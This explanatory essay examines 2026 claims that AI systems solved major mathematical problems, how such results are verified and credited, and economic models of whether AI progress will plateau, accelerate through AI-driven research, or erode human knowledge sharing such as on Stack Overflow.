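The best-known claims concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof, produced by an internal system, that they can break down because the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

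According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents (copies of the system working on parts of the task) produced the proof in 88 hours. Another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had resolved a related problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge later alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

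This dispute affects how much of the solution was new, as well as who deserves credit for it. If the allegation were true, part of the solution would have come from unpublished human work. Even if it is false, the rumour that a related question had been answered may have helped, by giving a good reason to spend a lot of compute on this one. Mathematicians also sensed that they were close. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that everyone had agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

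Mathematicians who later spoke to NPR believed the proof was technically correct, but had learned very little from its 166 pages. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code represents a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. It is also unclear whether the models answered the intended question. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

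On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge published their own 79-page paper on the equations. They claim that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team hadn't released.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spread out. The evidence for this claim is much better. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later the people who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the library states the hypothesis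 correctly, the code runs without errors and proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland checked the proof separately and reached the same result.

The Clay institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

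The proof also supports a claim in one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, that the Riemann function has no zeros in a region where the hypothesis also rules them out. That claim now looks true, whether or not the manuscript's argument is correct.

People contributed more to this result than to the ones on Bloom's list. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The result is strong evidence that a person and an AI system can together discover things people did not know, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

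OpenAI made three more large claims on 26 October. Two are public. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns turning a needle in as little space as possible. The other is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the people who first proposed that hypothesis are examining the disproof, though SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that their involvement doesn't certify it. The third claim concerns another Millennium problem, from quantum physics. OpenAI has given its 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, so outsiders can't yet judge it.

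### Results that no proof checker can judge

An AI system's contribution is harder to establish outside mathematics. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

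If the group is right, people may already have known about the discovery but not published it. Claude could still have contributed, for example by explaining the group's results or suggesting the next experiment. To find out, someone would have to compare what the researchers told Claude with what it told them. A literature search wouldn't be enough, because it can't find unpublished results.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a fairer test of research ability. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from the literature. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

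Two cases can't establish a general limit, and both models are older than Astra. But both cases differ from the problems on Bloom's list. In the Erdős test, someone had already stated each question precisely, and Lean could check whether the model's answer was complete. An open-ended project also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean, and no program can check those decisions. This fits the pattern in reasoning models, which have improved most where computers can check the answers.

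### Old methods or new ideas?

A result can be new even if every idea in it is old. A defender of the plateau claim could accept all the verified proofs and still argue that AI is only recombining human methods, and that it will level off once it has tried the useful combinations. Assessing this argument would require knowing whether any of the solutions contains a new idea.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of ways a model might solve a problem. At one end, it reproduces a solution already in the literature, as GPT-5 did in October 2025. Further along, it applies or combines known results in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They also warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

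Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He puts the unit distance problem and two others in a different class because they were famous and many papers had been written about them. The proof of problem 548 is harder to classify. Its ingredients are elementary, but the difficult part was choosing what to count, and one could reasonably call that choice a new idea.

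Astra settled problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, in all four attempts, and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs contain three different arguments. A model that had memorised a single proof would be unlikely to produce three. Published solutions can't explain the results either, because no solution to any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026, and none of the models Epoch AI had tested by late October had training data from after June.

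Another approach is to see whether other people can use the idea. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from before August 2026 that relied on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within a few days, related techniques led to solutions of other important problems. The AI was recombining human knowledge, since the branch already existed, but the connection was new and proved valuable. Much of what mathematicians admire in one another's work is of this kind. A connection like this should count as a new idea from a model if it would count as one from a person.

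This approach only works if somebody understands the solution, so it can't yet be used on the largest ones. Nobody knows whether the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis contain one deep idea or a very long calculation with known tools. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has begun to explain the methods. Bloom expects it to take time to work out how Astra's proof of problem 571 relates to the substantial earlier work on that problem.

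The verified proofs refute the strong version of the plateau claim in mathematics, that a system which starts from human solutions can't produce results people didn't have. They don't refute it for systems that only imitate, because Astra could test its Erdős proofs in Lean and correct them for many hours, and AlphaEvolve had a verifier to choose among its programs. We don't yet know whether AI will run out of useful combinations, but a model that tries them much faster than people do could make a lot of progress before that happened.

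All of these systems also worked on questions that already existed, or seemed to. The mathematician Daniel Litt writes that in his own research, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it, and neither Bloom's list nor the Millennium problems test that skill. OpenAI's October release might be a test of it. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions its manuscripts answer, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. They suspect that the model came up with those questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked whether it had.

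## What changes when the boundary of knowledge moves?

Once someone publishes a proof that AI found, later models can learn from it as well as from human work. This is consistent with the plateau claim, which predicts levelling off only if the boundary of knowledge stays still. So how far AI can go depends on what moves the boundary and how quickly.

### Three cases

The following model is an illustration invented here, and its round numbers don't come from any data. H is the quality of the best recorded solution to some kind of problem, and P is the performance of a system that learns from the record. The system catches up at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

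dP/dt = 0.5(H − P)

H starts at 100 and P at 60, so P initially rises at 20 points a year, which is half the gap. The rise slows as the gap shrinks, so the system closes about 39% of the initial gap in the first year.

In the first case, nobody adds to the record. The gap after t years is 40 × e^(−0.5t), so P is about 85 after two years. P then flattens out just below 100.

In the second case, people add 2 points a year to H. The gap stops shrinking when it reaches 4, because the system then gains 0.5 × 4 = 2 points a year, the same as H. From then on, P stays 4 points behind H and rises only as fast as people raise H.

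In the third case, the system's own results also enter the record. Suppose they add 0.02P points a year to H, so a system with P = 100 contributes as much as people do. The system usually performs below H, but it may occasionally beat the record if it makes many attempts. A higher P makes H rise faster, which in turn raises P. The table shows P in each case.

| Years | Record fixed | People add to it | People and the system add to it |
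|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 85 | 87 | 88 |
| 10 | 99.7 | 116 | 132 |
| 20 | 100 | 136 | 181 |

After two years, the three systems are only 3 points apart, so a short run of results can't show which case applies.

Learning faster from the record narrows a system's gap with people but doesn't by itself raise its long-run pace of improvement. In the second case, a system that closed the gap twice as quickly would settle 2 points behind people instead of 4, but would still gain only 2 points a year. More compute, or a better algorithm for learning from human text, brings a system to the boundary sooner, but raises its long-run pace only if it also helps the system move the boundary.

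The outcome depends on whether we assume H stays still, grows at a steady rate, or grows faster as P rises. In the third case, it also depends on how much more a better system contributes. The next table shows the percentage by which the system's contribution alone increases H each year when P and H are about equal.

| When performance doubles, the system's yearly contribution | Growth at 100 | Growth at 200 | Growth at 400 |
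|---|---|---|---|
| rises 1.4-fold | 2% | 1.4% | 1% |
| doubles | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| rises 2.8-fold | 2% | 2.8% | 4% |

Growth can therefore feed itself and still slow down, if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

### New ideas from old ones

One reason to expect the third case is that people often make new ideas by combining old ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares this to how an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to breed better ones. Each new variety can then become a parent.

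The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, they add 49 ideas, for a total of 149. These make 6,076 untried pairs, which add 61 more ideas. Continuing the calculation for four more rounds adds 109, 288, 1,332 and then about 17,000 ideas.

That last round would take about 1.7 million tests. If researchers could test only 10,000 pairs a year, they would find 100 useful ideas a year, however many pairs remained untried. Growth would then be steady, as in the second case, instead of explosive. Weitzman likewise concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of them. On this view, AI will probably run out of capacity to test combinations before it runs out of useful ones. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts left mathematicians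 with a similar backlog of results to check, because more than half of the main results had no proof in Lean.

Even unlimited testing need not produce explosive growth. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) looks at the quality of the best recipe, or combination of ingredients, since a better recipe makes the others irrelevant. Suppose the chance that a recipe scores above x is e^(−x). The best of N recipes then scores about ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand recipes and 13.8 for a million. Every further 2.3 points takes ten times as many recipes. With n ingredients there are 2^n possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but raises the best score by only about 0.69. For distributions like this one, Jones shows that such rapid growth in the number of recipes leads to exponential economic growth, a steady percentage each year.

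### The rising cost of ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher achieves less than 6% of what a researcher did then. They report research productivity also falling across a range of industries, products and firms.

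People have kept up growth by putting more effort into research, and the second case depends on their continuing to do so. If the number of researchers stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, people would add less and less to H each year, and the second case would come to resemble the first. AI could prevent this by doing research itself, since a company can copy a trained system much faster than a university can train a scientist.

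Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the benchmark behind these results, asking why we should expect constant research effort to produce constant percentage growth. Twenty doublings under Moore's law multiply the number of components on a chip by about a million, so each researcher now adds far more components than one did in the 1970s, despite contributing a smaller share of each doubling. But whichever benchmark is used, keeping chips improving at the old percentage rate takes many more researchers.

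### Minutes or years to test an idea

Most ideas fail, so making a discovery usually involves testing many that don't work. This can take a lot of work even when each test is quick. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, contestants have made 82 improvements, which together cut the training time 33-fold. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500, though METR considers the estimate very uncertain. Contestants said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

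In many other fields, researchers also have to wait. Cells need time to divide, and a trial of a preventive heart drug must last until some patients have had heart attacks. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI made the design work 100 times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 8.02, making the whole process only about 1.25 times as fast.

Better predictions could help more. If they meant that one in five candidates passed instead of one in ten, a company would need half as many trials for each successful drug. With more money, it could also run more trials at once. But each trial would still take eight years, so the company would have to wait that long for results that could correct a mistaken prediction.

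The difference compounds when each result helps researchers choose what to try next. Suppose every cycle of proposing and testing improves a field's best solution by 1%. A field that completes 100 cycles a year would improve 2.7-fold in a year, while one that completes a cycle every ten years would need 1,000 years. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check a result quickly, AI could plausibly add to the record fast enough for the third case to apply. In medicine, AI might produce far more hypotheses than people do, while the record of tested treatments grew at roughly the old pace.

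### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI research is an especially important field for the third case because its results improve the systems that help with the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback can sustain acceleration without more people or compute only if each point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index makes research about 15% more productive. The threshold comes from a condition that multiplies three numbers:

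return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of software on AI capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software became about three times as efficient each year while the inputs to research also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the effect of software on capability, because the index rises 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold (a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm), and they assume that better software has the same effect as more compute. The missing number, the effect of one index point on research, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

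A threefold improvement in software raises the index by 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points. At the threshold, those 7.1 points triple research effort, which is enough to improve software threefold again in the same time. Above the threshold, each threefold improvement takes less time than the one before.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the index. They assume Claude 3.7 Sonnet had little effect on productivity. For recent models, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. At this rate, 7.1 points raise research effort only 1.9-fold, so progress would slow unless companies kept adding people or chips. The three numbers multiply to about 0.56.

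The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. METR surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anson Ho estimates that software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table applies the formula to these alternatives and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in software | AI doubles research productivity | AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
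| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the two highest estimates combined give a value above 1, and both probably overstate the loop's strength. The engineers' reported gain is probably too high, and it covers human tasks but not the rest of the research process. If software is improving tenfold a year, the inputs to research may also be growing more than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The present loop therefore looks too weak to sustain acceleration, but in a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

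The effect of each index point also seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

An acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes only one cheaper. Even if that one became free, the total cost would only halve. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from the common observation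 that AI can contribute to frontier research by itself but has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

Acceleration could also stay within fields where testing is easy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Broad capabilities might follow if an AI system good at optimising algorithms discovered, say, a way to learn from far fewer examples.

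Their calculation leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Companies could therefore keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't, as long as they could keep buying more chips and data.

A company might not notice at first that it had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition by comparing the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. It points out that improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without compounding. The three cases above also looked almost alike after two years.

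### Will people keep adding to the record?

The second and third cases assume that people go on adding 2 points a year. If they relied on AI and added only 1, and the system added nothing, P would settle 2 points behind H instead of 4. The gap would be smaller because human knowledge was growing more slowly, but AI would seem to be catching up.

The clearest evidence that people now contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) studied the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Posts fell from around 60,000 a week to 40,000. Activity had already been declining for years, so the researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two were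 Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT, and two were mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly at the time.

Compared with those sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25%. The true effect may be larger, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the other sites too. Novices and experts both posted less, and posts received about as many votes as before, so ChatGPT wasn't replacing only beginners' questions or poor ones.

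The decline has since become much steeper. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed over two million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the number of new questions was about 80% below the earlier trend. It fell fastest for the most widely discussed languages, which also gave AI the most text to learn from. PPC Land reports 1,442 new questions in July 2026, 99.3% fewer than at the peak in March 2014. *Questions Humans Still Ask* (Poleg) points out that this peak came long before generative AI, so AI can't account for the whole fall.

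The questions that remain are harder. Among those about Python, the share that Han and colleagues classed as advanced rose from about 15% to 54%, while the share classed as basic fell from 33% to 7%. Even so, people seem to post fewer advanced questions than they would have on the old trend, though the drop is far smaller than for basic ones. Of every 100 questions expected on that trend, about 15 would have been advanced. An 80% fall leaves 20 questions, of which about 11 would be advanced. This estimate is rough because it applies the fall across all 30 languages to the mix for Python.

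The effect on Wikipedia is less clear. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles similar to what ChatGPT writes lost readers compared with other articles. They also seemed to receive fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research suggesting that language models make it easier for new editors to start but raise the standard their contributions must meet.

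Fewer public questions don't necessarily mean that people are discovering less. A programmer who gets an answer from AI may use the time saved on a harder problem. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that the reasoning people used to post publicly may have moved to private chats and company documents. In that case, the public record grows more slowly while AI companies' records grow faster. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this would favour whichever company attracted users first, because it could learn from conversations its rivals couldn't see.

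In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to show how a useful AI adviser could damage shared knowledge. When people work on their own problems, they also learn things that are useful to others. Accurate personal advice from AI gives them less reason to do that work. Each person may make better decisions for now, but people stop replenishing the general knowledge they share. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, that knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

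This warning is based on a model rather than on measurements. In the basic version of the economists' model, AI can't produce new knowledge without people, but real systems have now proved new theorems. When the economists let AI produce some knowledge by itself, general knowledge still declined but no longer fell to zero. In the three-case model, the outcome depends on whether the system adds more to H than people stop adding. Mathematics might gain overall, while a field that relies on people reporting years of practical experience might lose.

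How AI companies collect what people know could matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), another theoretical study, found that an AI system that updates too quickly can't reliably improve what a community learns. Systems trained on a single topic or on people close to one another improved learning, but replacing them with one global system made it worse on at least one subject.
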